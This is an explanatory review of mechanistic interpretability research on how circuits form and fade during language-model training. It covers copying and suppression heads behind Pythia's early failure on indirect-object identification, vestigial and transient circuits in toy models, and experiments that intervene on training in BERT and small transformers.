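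On the stricter measure, which also requires "Mary" to gain on a name that isn't in the prompt, two of the four intervals include zero. The intervals are also less reliable than they look, because Dahiya and Blondin resampled whole templates before resampling prompts and had only three templates for the released models and four for the retrained one. Three templates can form only ten different resamples. When they resampled name pairs instead, all eight intervals were above zero, but those intervals don't account for how results might differ with other templates.

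#### Swapping the name that a head reads

Control-mean replacement shows that the heads push towards the wrong answer, but not that they copy a name. For example, they might push towards "John" because something marks it as repeated. Dahiya and Blondin tested for copying by changing only the content that the heads read at S1.

Suppose the donor prompt has "Paul" at S1 but keeps "John" at S2. The researchers take the value vectors that the listed heads compute at S1 in the donor prompt and insert them into the run on the original prompt. They change nothing else. The heads should still support "John" if they only boost a repeated name, but they should support "Paul" if they copy the name at S1.

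The heads supported the substituted name. In the released 160M model, its logit rose by 2.257 and the logit of the original repeated name fell by 2.025. The other models showed the same pattern with smaller changes, including a rise of 0.754 and a fall of 0.732 at 410M, and a rise of 0.417 and a fall of 0.364 at 1B. The three-name margin improved in all four models, with every interval above zero. This is the best evidence that these are copying heads, and it comes from six to eight templates per model, about twice as many as the control-mean result used.

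In a separate ranking, Dahiya and Blondin listed the five heads whose outputs most directly favoured the repeated name at the 160M floor. All five are among the 21, and four pass a test of whether the head attends to the repeated name and writes it to the output.

#### Are these heads special?

Many heads attend to names, so replacing any similar group might have had the same effect. Dahiya and Blondin built 200 comparison groups from other heads in the same layers, matched on six properties, such as how much they attend to each name and how large their outputs are. On a new set of prompts, replacing the copying heads in the released 160M model raised the logit difference by 1.092. Replacing a comparison group changed it by −0.023 to +0.056.

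In the retrained model, the gap almost disappeared. The copying heads raised the logit difference by 0.319, and the best comparison group raised it by 0.316. On the three-name margin, at least one comparison group did better than the copying heads.

The comparison is also a somewhat weaker test than it seems, because the copying heads were all the heads that passed the first screen, so every head in the comparison groups had failed it. The result shows that attention to names and large outputs are not enough to explain the harm. It can't show that no other heads have the same function, because the screen would have put any such heads on the list of copying heads.

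### Other explanations for the wrong preference

Alternatively, the model might detect the match between S1 and S2 and give that name an extra boost. If so, putting "John" in both places should raise its logit by more than the sum of the increases from each place alone. Dahiya and Blondin measured all the combinations and found that the joint effect was smaller than the sum in all four models, by 1.052 in the released 160M model. This rules out a strong boost, but a weak one could still exist, because a head that divides its attention between two mentions of "John" would also make the joint effect smaller than the sum.

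The harm might also come from a signal at S2 that marks the name as a repetition. *Detection Without Suppression*, an ICML 2026 paper that appears to be an earlier version of the same study, reports that a linear probe could tell repeated from non-repeated names at S2 with 99% accuracy during the drop. The probe was already about 89% accurate when the model's parameters were random, so most of that accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model had learned.

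Dahiya and Blondin found the corresponding direction in the residual stream and removed it at the floor. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. It should have risen if the direction had been causing the wrong preference. Removing random directions made little difference. The information that "John" is a repetition was therefore present at S2 and, if anything, slightly useful, but the model lacked a mechanism that made enough use of it.

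They also checked whether the copying heads had already learned to direct their attention in a way that limits the damage, by comparing the heads' normal attention with a version that split the same total equally between S1 and S2. The three-name margin differed by less than 0.02 in every case they tested, so there is no sign of a sizeable early correction of this kind.

### Tracing the suppressing head backward

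Dahiya and Blondin had so far studied heads chosen at the floor. They next chose the head in each model that lowered the logit difference most when replaced with its mean at the final checkpoint, and traced it backward through training. In the 160M model, replacing this head, L8H9, lowered the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131, although the correct name still had the higher logit on 77.7% of prompts.

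L8H9 attends from END to the second "John" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "John". The researchers measured the same head at earlier checkpoints:

| Training step | Attention from END to S2 | Direct effect on the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
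| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

At the floor, the head gives less than 1% of its attention to S2, and a thousand steps later it gives 85%. Its effect on the logit grows more slowly, and more than three-quarters of it develops after step 3,000. The delay is even clearer in L12H12, the chosen head at 410M. Its attention to S2 rises from 0.062 at the floor to 0.722 at step 3,000, but its direct effect on the repeated name's logit is then only −0.246, compared with −2.105 at the end of training.

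Dahiya and Blondin measured Pythia-1B only at the floor and at the end of training, so they can say that L11H0 was weak at first and strong later, but not when it changed.

These results describe what the head does, but a small direct effect doesn't prove that the model would behave the same without it. Dahiya and Blondin made a more direct comparison in the two 160M models. They chose a larger group of suppressing heads at the end of training, then replaced the outputs of both these and the copying heads in the same way at a series of checkpoints. In the retrained model, the copying heads were already harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint tested, while the suppressing heads didn't become reliably helpful until step 6,000. This confirms that the harmful copying came first, though it may have begun before step 1,800.

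### Transplanting the final head into the early model

The backward trace shows that L8H9 developed as accuracy recovered, but other parts of the model were changing too. To test whether changing this head alone could improve the early model, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final parameters into the checkpoint where accuracy was lowest.

The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. The final model's value is 3.790, so the share of the gap that the transplant closed is

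$$\frac{0.849 - (-0.753)}{3.790 - (-0.753)} = \frac{1.602}{4.543} \approx 35.3\%$$

The same experiment worked in the larger models:

| Model | At the floor | After the transplant | At the end | Share of the gap closed | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

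The transplanted head improves the answer, so the early layers must already have been supplying inputs it could use. This fits the finding that the floor model contained information about the repetition.

As a control, the researchers also transplanted eight unrelated heads together. This widened the gap by 4.7% at 160M, but closed 10.7% of it at 410M and 5.9% at 1B. The result is more convincing because the control used more heads than the main experiment. But the researchers tested only one random group per model, and they excluded the 20 heads that contributed most directly to the correct name, which were the most likely to help.

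An activation graft gave a closer comparison between two individual heads. Inserting L8H9's final output into the floor model raised the logit difference by 0.583, compared with 0.013 for another head whose output vector had a similar length.

The early version of L8H9 also differs from the final one in more than strength. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied its output at the floor by 16, the logit difference rose only to −0.535 and accuracy only to 36.3%. Training had to change where the head attended and what it wrote.

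The suppressing head doesn't account for the whole recovery, though. In the 410M model, it closed 67.9% of the gap by itself. When the researchers also added the final parameters of the eight heads that write the correct name most strongly, the recovery rose to 88.1%. The mature model therefore both lowers "John" and raises "Mary".

L8H9 also depends on earlier layers. Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt without a repetition lowered the final head's attention to S2 from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost none of this effect travelled directly from the MLP to the head, so the information must pass through other components, which Dahiya and Blondin did not identify.

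### What the backward trace missed

The backward trace was accurate about L8H9. The head does little at the floor, becomes active soon afterwards and can improve the early model when transplanted into it. Someone with only this evidence could reasonably conclude that the model failed at step 2,000 because the suppressing head had not yet developed.

But the absence of a suppressor doesn't explain why "John" needed suppressing. The copying heads are the missing part of the explanation. L8H9 isn't one of them, and its history doesn't show which heads are.

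Choosing more heads at the final checkpoint wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. Replacing the copying heads' outputs with their control means had strongly improved the answer at the floor, but by the time accuracy recovered, it helped less and no longer did so consistently. In the comparison at many checkpoints, the effect eventually reversed in the released 160M model, so that replacing these outputs made the answer worse. A researcher who found these heads in the final model would have described them as helpful, with no reason to suspect that they had once pushed the model towards the wrong name.

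The retrained model didn't show the same later reversal, possibly because its training ended too soon. According to its model card, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), that run lasted 10,000 steps, compared with 143,000 for the released model, so its final checkpoint is early by Pythia's standards. The two runs also reached their floors at different steps, 2,850 and 2,000.

### Other models and tasks

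Dahiya and Blondin ran parts of the investigation on larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 runs, OLMo and other tasks. The numbers are changes in the task score when they replaced the item in the second column. The sizes of the changes aren't comparable across rows, because the interventions and some of the scores differ:

| Model or task | What they replaced | Early change | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
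| IOI, Pythia-2.8B | The second "John" in the text | +0.456 | −4.076 |
| IOI, Pythia-6.9B | State at S2 | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| IOI, Pythia-12B | State at S2 | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| IOI, two GPT-2 runs | Output of the first MLP | +1.123, +1.472 | −4.081, −4.607 |
| IOI, two GPT-2 runs | The head that later suppresses most | −0.002, −0.002 | −1.928, −1.506 |
| IOI, OLMo-1B | State at S2 | +0.045 | −5.137 |
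| Greater-than, Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B | State at the starting year | +0.082, +0.097, +0.319 | −0.737, −0.667, −0.733 |
| Subject–verb agreement | State at the distracting noun | +0.020 | +0.022 |

The GPT-2 runs come closest to repeating the main result. At step 1,500, both runs preferred the repeated name, and information from the first MLP strengthened this wrong preference. Removing the head that would later become the suppressing head had almost no effect. But the researchers didn't search for copying heads in GPT-2, so they don't know whether the same kind of head caused the wrong preference.

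The OLMo result is weaker. At the early checkpoint, the model's accuracy was 43.7%, not far below chance, and disrupting S2 improved the logit difference by only 0.045. The interval is above zero, but a small effect at one early checkpoint is limited evidence for a lasting feature of that training run.

On the greater-than task, the effect of the starting year changes from harmful to helpful in all three Pythia models. The 410M model was already right on 55.3% of prompts at the early checkpoint, so a component or state can reverse its effect even when the model never falls below chance. Someone who saw only the accuracy curves would have no reason to look for such a reversal.

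The researchers also tried a fact-recall task with a competing answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Italy is Rome. The capital of France is". Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7% by the end of training. A head that suppresses the competing answer in the final model had almost no effect during the drop. This resembles the IOI case, but the researchers did not test whether copying heads caused the early failure.

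Subject-verb agreement is the exception, because disrupting the noun between the subject and the verb had a small positive effect throughout training. Yet Yao and colleagues found that the leading heads in the agreement circuit changed in Pythia-1B. An effect at one position in the prompt can therefore keep its sign while the heads that carry the information change.

No other group appears to have repeated the copying and suppression experiments yet. *Detection Without Suppression* reports nearly the same changes at S2, +0.94 during the drop and −4.13 after recovery, but if it is an earlier stage of the same study, it does not independently confirm the result. The closest independent work concerns other behaviours. Xu, for example, found that L5H7 was one of Pythia-1B's two strongest induction heads when induction first formed, but had fallen to the minimum score for an induction head by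 the end of training.

### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin explain what pushed the models below chance, but not why copying develops before suppression. They suggest that suppression may become useful only after other heads have made the repeated name likely. This fits *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), which describes copy-suppression heads as lowering only what earlier components already predict. Before any head copies the name, a suppression head would have little to lower and would hardly reduce the model's loss.

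The training text could also determine the order. Names and other words often repeat in ordinary text, so copying is frequently a good guess. Sentences that require the other name are presumably rarer. Dahiya and Blondin tested this idea by training small models.

In the simplest version, each example had three symbols. Usually all three were different and the correct output was the last one. In 2% to 10% of examples, the last symbol repeated the first, and the correct output was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on the rare examples before learning them, as expected, since a model that always copies the last symbol gets every rare example wrong. More informatively, disrupting the repeated symbol helped at first and hurt later in nine of the ten models, as disrupting S2 did in Pythia.

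They also trained language models on text from Wikipedia and replaced a fixed share of the sequences with IOI sentences:

| Share of IOI sentences | Lowest accuracy during the drop | Final accuracy on new names |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 28.3% |
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% |
| 30% | No drop | 75.7% |

The model with no IOI sentences never learned the task and ended up preferring the repeated name. With 30% IOI sentences, accuracy never dropped below its starting value, so a model can learn IOI without first falling below chance. The drops at 5% and 15% are small, and with 300 test prompts, sampling error alone could put either accuracy 5 or 6 percentage points from its true value. But the drop recurred with all three random seeds at both rates, which is stronger evidence of a real drop than its size.

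Two more models, trained only on ordinary web text, also developed a negative logit difference, and disrupting S2 improved it at 110 of 111 checkpoints. However, neither model later developed a strong preference for the correct name. These runs show that harmful sensitivity to repetition can arise without special training examples, but they do not explain the recovery.

All these experiments change the training data. To find out whether suppression depends on copying, researchers would have to prevent or delay copying during training and see whether the suppressing heads still develop.

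### How a stable algorithm can have an unstable beginning

These results can be consistent with the finding by Tigges and colleagues that the IOI algorithm stays stable in Pythia, because the two studies mostly describe different periods. Tigges and colleagues began measuring once every type of head had appeared in the circuit. The floors come at about 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia-1B and 4.2 billion in the two smaller models, within or near the period when name movers first appear. The ratios Tigges and colleagues measured could therefore be stable for the rest of training even though the models had earlier preferred the wrong name.

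The final algorithm also uses both operations that Dahiya and Blondin describe. In the mature 160M model, name movers copy "Mary" and copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely. L8H9 behaves like a copy-suppression head, although the studies did not compare their lists of heads. At the floor, the model already had heads that copy names but lacked the suppression.

L4H6 may connect the two studies. It is among the 21 heads that copy the wrong name at step 2,000, and Tigges and colleagues classify a head with the same index as a name mover from about 4 billion tokens, almost exactly the same point in training. If both studies used the same release of the model, they may have measured the same copying behaviour. The test for name movers checks whether a head would copy a name that it attends to, but not whether it attends to the right one, so a head that copies the wrong name in an IOI prompt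 can pass.

This affects the claim that the appearance of name movers caused the models to learn IOI. In the 160M model, heads that can copy names were present when accuracy was at its lowest. They could help only after something directed them to "Mary" or cancelled their support for "John". L8H9 can only cancel L4H6's support for "John", because it is four layers later and can't change where L4H6 attends.

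The studies differ on how far back a final-checkpoint analysis applies. Tigges and colleagues suggest that it may provide insight into earlier phases of training. For IOI in these models, the evidence supports this only back to about the point where accuracy recovers. Before then, at step 2,000, the model gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary", which is the opposite of what the final algorithm would produce.

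## Mechanisms that do not last, and whether they shaped what followed

The heads in Pythia that copied the wrong name were harmful at step 2,000, but their effect weakened and became inconsistent as accuracy recovered. This one case doesn't show how often early mechanisms fade, or whether the finished model would have turned out differently without them.

Researchers compare behaviour or circuits across many checkpoints to learn how often mechanisms fade. They have to change the training run to learn whether a mechanism mattered for later development, because an ablation at one checkpoint does not affect the rest of training. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial tasks.

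### A shortcut that appears only on unfamiliar inputs

A circuit is *vestigial* if the model needed it early in training and still has it, but no longer needs it for the training task. Such a circuit might have no effect on any prompt that resembles the training data, so ablation on those prompts would not detect it.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, report a likely example in toy models. They trained 270 transformers of one to three layers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Under a *counting* rule, a string is true if it has as many "(" as ")". Under a *nesting* rule, every ")" must also close an earlier "(". Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could score perfectly in training with either rule. The unfamiliar test strings satisfied only the counting rule. For example, "())("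 has two of each symbol, but the second ")" closes nothing.

On the test strings, some models followed neither rule and instead answered true if the first symbol was "(" and false if it was ")". On familiar strings, this shortcut would label every true string correctly but only half of the false ones, for an accuracy of 75%. Yet these models labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. They must have had a better method for familiar strings, as well as something that applied the shortcut to unfamiliar ones.

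Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a mechanism that does nothing to reduce the loss tends to disappear. Eighteen of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay followed the shortcut on unfamiliar strings, and none of the 60 trained with it did. Many one-layer models that ended up with the counting rule also seem to have followed the shortcut on such strings earlier in training. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that the shortcut is a vestigial circuit, which the 18 models learned to suppress only on familiar strings.

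The evidence is behavioural, however, because the researchers did not locate the circuit by ablation. It is also unclear whether the models ever needed the shortcut. The plot of these periods omits checkpoints where a model got fewer than 99% of familiar strings right, so it shows the shortcut only in models that had already learned the task. An earlier checkpoint that scored about 75% on familiar strings by following the first symbol would be better evidence.

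The same models show why ablation on familiar prompts can miss a mechanism. When Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

An unhelpful mechanism isn't always a leftover from earlier training. In the deeper models, certain heads attended to different symbols depending on whether the nesting was broken at that point in the string. Models with these heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But in models with one common type of these heads, flattening the heads' attention made the models follow the rule more often, so the heads had hindered them. Weight decay should make leftover heads rarer, but it made this type more common. Li and colleagues suggest that the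 heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or useful heads that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

### In-context learning that gives way to memorising

A model can work out a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters (*in-context learning*), or rely on associations that training has stored in its parameters (*in-weights learning*). In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on synthetic data that either strategy could solve. In-context learning emerged first, then disappeared as in-weights learning took over. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the disappearance. Until then, researchers had largely assumed that once a model acquired in-context learning, it would keep it.

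Later experiments showed that whether in-context learning fades depends on the training data. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in-context learning partly competes and partly cooperates with a strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning. The model learns in-context learning faster, but training eventually favours the other strategy. When the researchers made the examples in the prompt match the item that the model had to label, training no longer favoured the other strategy in the long run, and in-context learning persisted.

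Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits behind a similar replacement. Their toy model has two layers, each with one attention block and one MLP. It reads a sequence in which each item is one of ten states, and predicts the next state. A *Markov chain* generates each sequence, which means the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The researchers fixed a set of $K$ chains before training and drew every training sequence from them.

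The model can generalise by counting what has happened in the sequence so far. Suppose the sequence has $n$ states, state $\tau$ has occurred $n_\tau$ times, and it has followed the current state $\mu$ on $m_{\tau\mu}$ of the $n_\mu$ occasions when $\mu$ was followed by anything. The model could estimate the probability of $\tau$ from single states or from pairs:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{single}}(\tau) = \frac{n_\tau + 1}{n + 10} \qquad\qquad \hat{\pi}_{\text{pair}}(\tau \mid \mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + 10}$$

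If state A makes up 25 of the first 100 states, the single-state estimate for A is 26/110, or about 0.24. If A has followed the current state 14 times out of 20, the pair estimate is 15/30, or 0.50. The pair estimate is better because it uses the current state.

The model can instead memorise the $K$ chains, work out which one produced the sequence, and look up that chain's probabilities. This needs a shorter sequence but fails on new chains. The model can identify the chain from single states or from pairs, so there are four strategies in all, each with its own circuit:

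| Strategy | Attention in layer 1 | What the rest of the circuit does |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | Spread over the sequence | The first MLP turns the average into a prediction |
| Generalise from pairs | On the previous state | Attention in layer 2 finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed them, as an induction head does |
| Memorise, using single states | Spread over the sequence | Both MLPs combine the average with the current state to retrieve the chain's probabilities |
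| Memorise, using pairs | On the previous state | The first MLP encodes each pair, attention in layer 2 averages the codes, and the second MLP retrieves the probabilities |

Gibson and colleagues found these circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its mean. They traced the pair-memorising circuit at the final checkpoint, and each of the other three at the checkpoint where the model's predictions came closest to that circuit's strategy. A search at the final checkpoint alone would have missed both single-state circuits, because they do not last to the end of training.

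Every model began by generalising from single states. Models with fewer than about 94 chains then memorised. Those with more abruptly learned to generalise from pairs, but models with up to roughly 7,000 chains should eventually switch to memorising. That upper limit is an extrapolation, and another method gives about 5,000.

After this switch, attention in layer 1 still goes to the previous state, as it did in the generalising circuit, but attention in layer 2 averages over the whole sequence instead of finding matches. A circuit can therefore be temporary even though one of its components keeps the same function.

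The earlier circuit might also leave traces in its replacement. With 32 chains, a small set of connections reproduced the memorising model's predictions well, but with 128 chains the researchers had to add many more. They associate the extra connections with models above the threshold of 94 chains, which generalise from pairs before they memorise. However, the model with 64 chains, below that threshold, also needed many extra connections. The number of chains to memorise is therefore at least as likely to explain them as the model's history.

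### Repeated switching in full-size models

In these toy models, one strategy usually replaces another permanently, but Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that large language models can switch back and forth between strategies. They tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, another open model, on prompts where a shallow pattern and the real task lead to different answers.

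One prompt gives the examples 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then asks for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the sequence 1, 2, 3 will answer 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Scores also swung on tests with reversed labels, common misconceptions and trick questions. They stayed steady on ten ordinary datasets, so tracking only standard performance would not have revealed the swings. The swings remained when Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of counting correct answers. One more training step barely changed those probabilities, even with a large learning rate. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

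Wen and colleagues propose that general circuits compete for limited capacity with shallow ones that the model learned earlier, and that recent training text determines which kind dominates. This is a conjecture, because the study is behavioural and did not locate either kind of circuit. The general circuit might break down and form again within 40 billion tokens, or both circuits might persist while their relative influence changes. The second possibility seems more plausible because the score recovered so completely. Ablating the same heads at all three checkpoints would be a first step in distinguishing them.

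The model also does not switch on every dataset at once. A checkpoint that follows the shallow pattern on one dataset often generalises on another, although results were more consistent across datasets in larger models. A circuit from the final checkpoint could therefore describe only one of the ways the model handled a task during its last few hundred billion tokens of training.

The state of a checkpoint can also affect what further training produces. Wen and colleagues compared two OLMo 3 checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. But the two checkpoints differ in all their parameters, so we can't tell from this comparison which mechanism was responsible.

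### What an intervention on training can show

To isolate one mechanism, researchers can start two runs from the same parameters and data and suppress the mechanism in one of them. The effect on the finished model depends on how the mechanism relates to what comes later:

| Relation to the later mechanism | Expected result of suppressing the early one |
|---|---|
| Precursor: the later mechanism builds on it | The later mechanism forms late, weakly or not at all |
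| Competitor: it takes up capacity or learning signal | The later mechanism forms sooner or becomes stronger |
| By-product: it has no influence on the later mechanism | The later mechanism is unchanged |

The suppression should end well before the final measurement. If it continues to the end, the finished model still lacks the mechanism, and any damage could come from that rather than from its absence earlier in training. If both runs end under identical conditions, a difference between them must have come from earlier in training.

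A by-product is the hardest of the three to establish, because suppressing it should make no difference to what develops later. Researchers would need enough runs to rule out a small effect and would have to check that the suppression worked.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind in a real language model. Its co-author Saphra argues that researchers should study a model's training history. The test used BERT, an older type of model that predicts words hidden anywhere in a text. Some BERT heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object, and the paper calls this *syntactic attention structure*.

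In ordinary training, syntactic attention rose abruptly at around 20,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at BLiMP, which tests whether it prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. This order is consistent with the attention being a precursor to the improvement. But among runs with different random seeds, those with more syntactic attention did not do better on BLiMP, which gave reason to doubt that the attention mattered.

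Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and so suppresses it, while a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. The term applies to every head, so the researchers didn't need to know in advance which heads would specialise.

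These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model:

| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

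Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered the BLiMP score, as expected if grammatical ability builds on this attention. However, the penalty used to suppress it was still active at the end of training, so the result doesn't show whether the model needed this attention earlier or only at the end. Grammatically related words are often close together, so some of the drop may have come from discouraging attention to nearby words in general. The score of 0.67 is still well above the 0.50 expected by chance, and Chen and colleagues accept that the model found other ways to represent some of the grammar.

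Suppressing syntactic attention temporarily is a better test of whether it shaped later development. When the researchers lifted the penalty on syntactic attention early, it developed sooner and more sharply than in ordinary training. They infer that it competes with another useful strategy, which begins to develop at about 6,000 steps when the penalty is on. Suppressing syntactic attention for much longer than that prevented its sudden rise even after the penalty ended. Lifting the penalty while the other strategy was developing produced the worst models.

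The late-release runs also had less time to train without the penalty, but the pattern was the same when the researchers measured every model 50,000 steps after release. The long-suppressed models had the same objective as the others during those steps and still didn't develop the usual structure, which is good evidence that early events can have a lasting effect.

The benefit of brief suppression is less certain. Chen and colleagues report the drop in loss from 1.77 to 1.75 as statistically significant, but it is only about 1.4 times its standard error when calculated from the rounded figures. They also picked the 3,000-step setting because it had the lowest loss, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

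In this case, syntactic attention is a precursor of grammatical ability and a competitor of the other strategy. A mechanism can be both because each term describes its relation to another mechanism.

### Supplying part of an induction head in advance

After the BERT study, researchers applied similar interventions to induction heads in toy models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports experiments in which a model had to label an item by finding the right label earlier in the prompt. The researchers fixed, or *clamped*, one step of the computation in its finished form while the model learned the rest, the reverse of suppressing it.

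To clamp the previous-token step, they forced a head in layer 1 to attend only to the previous token. To clamp the matching step, they forced a head in layer 2 to attend only to the correct label. They could also clamp the copying step by setting the model's output directly from the head's attention to the two possible labels.

If the induction head formed late because the previous-token step was missing, supplying that step should have made the head form much sooner. Most versions of that clamp shifted the sudden improvement only slightly. Clamping every head in layer 1 shifted it more, but this also stops the whole layer from attending anywhere else. So although the previous-token step is part of the finished circuit, its absence doesn't seem to be what delays the circuit's formation.

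A component may have to exist before a circuit works and still have little influence on when the circuit forms. This limits what researchers can infer from the order in which components appear.

### Competition between circuits

Gibson and colleagues used interventions on training to find out why their model memorises below about 94 chains and generalises above that number. They describe the model's prediction as a mixture of the predictions from two circuits, $a$ and $b$:

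$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Training raises the weight $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The weight also scales each circuit's learning signal. At a weight of 0.9, the signal to $a$ is multiplied by 0.9 and the signal to $b$ by 0.1. A small early lead for one circuit can therefore grow until the other almost stops improving, even if the other would have been better in the end.

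If this account is right, changing how fast one circuit forms should change which circuit the model ends up using. The researchers slowed the growth of previous-state attention, which the pair-generalising circuit needs, by scaling down its gradient. This about doubled the threshold number of chains the model needed to generalise. The altered run used the same architecture and could represent the same circuits, so timing is the best explanation.

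In another experiment, they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the true identity of the chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This result supports the same account but is a weaker test, because the intervention also gave the model information it would normally have to compute.

The first result doesn't necessarily conflict with the clamping experiments, in which supplying previous-token attention made little difference, because slowing a step can turn it into the bottleneck even if it wasn't one before. The tasks also differ, and the clamping experiments measured when a circuit formed, not which of two circuits became dominant.

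#### An early route that helps to build the final circuit

Gibson and colleagues also describe a route that helps the pair-generalising circuit form but is absent from the finished circuit. To study this, they reduced the model to a simpler one without MLPs, whose prediction is a weighted mix of four routes. Early in training, a direct route from layer 1 to the output has about a third of the weight. The finished circuit instead uses a route through the attention in layer 2.

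In the training sequences, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to be the same as the previous one, as in "A, B, A". Attending to the previous state therefore helps the direct route a little, even before layer 2 has learned to use that information. For a sequence of length $N$, previous-state attention initially grows at a rate of about

$$\frac{w_B F_1}{N}$$

where $w_B$ is the weight of the direct route and $F_1 \approx 0.08$ measures how much more often a state returns after two steps. This gives layer 1 an initial push towards the attention pattern that the induction head will later need.

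To test the account, the researchers resampled the second-to-last state in each sequence, which removed the tendency to return. Previous-state attention then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, as their theory predicts if layer 1 has to wait for layer 2. The direct route therefore gives the circuit a faster start but isn't essential. Examining only the finished circuit would not show that this route had played any part.

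### A training aid that leaves no trace

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, went further by temporarily adding something to a toy model and testing what remained after they took it away. The model sees pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys, and has to recall its value. The researchers added a bias to each head's attention scores:

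$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + g(t)\,B_{i-j}$$

The left term of the sum is the usual scaled match between query and key. $B_{i-j}$ is a learned number for each distance between two positions, and the gate $g(t)$ controls how strongly it counts at training step $t$. The formula leaves out another bias that had almost no effect on this task.

When the model could set the gate freely, it reached 77.2% accuracy but scored only 9.5% with the gate at zero. It had come to depend on the bias. Yang and colleagues then compared different gate schedules, averaging over five seeds:

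| Gate during training | Accuracy with the gate at zero |
|---|---|
| Zero throughout | 9.1% |
| 0.5, then faded to zero between steps 600 and 1,050 | 73.4% |
| 0.5, then switched to zero at step 600 | 9.7% |
| 0.5, then switched to zero at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| Learned freely, then zero for 2,550 more steps | 17.8% |

The model with the faded gate and the one that switched at step 1,050 both trained for their last 2,550 steps without the bias. They had the same architecture and final training conditions, but their accuracy differed by 44 percentage points. The bias helped the model form a circuit that could work without it, but only if the researchers removed the bias gradually.

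Ablating the bias in the finished model would have no effect, because its gate is already at zero. But the model trained without the bias from the start didn't learn the task. An influence that is decisive for how a circuit forms can therefore be absent from the final model.

The researchers say the new circuit consolidated after the gate had reached zero. In all three seeds they traced, ablating a single head first had a clear effect at step 1,200. But they measured only every 300 steps, so the effect could have appeared at any time after step 900, when the gate was still fading. Attention to the correct value, another sign of the circuit, first passed its threshold at step 1,500, which places it after the fade.

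The researchers added the bias themselves, so the result shows what a temporary influence can do but not whether language models develop such aids on their own. Training lasted only 3,600 steps, and a longer run without the bias might have succeeded. The effect also depends on the task. A similar pattern appeared when the model had to recall what had followed a repeated token, but on linear regression the model learned nearly as well without the bias as it did when the bias was faded out.

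### Why these tests are rare in large models

Measuring an ablation's effect takes a few runs of an existing model, whereas an intervention on training requires training new models. The four conditions in the table from the BERT study, with three seeds each, took 12 training runs. The same design for a model trained on 5 trillion tokens would use 60 trillion tokens.

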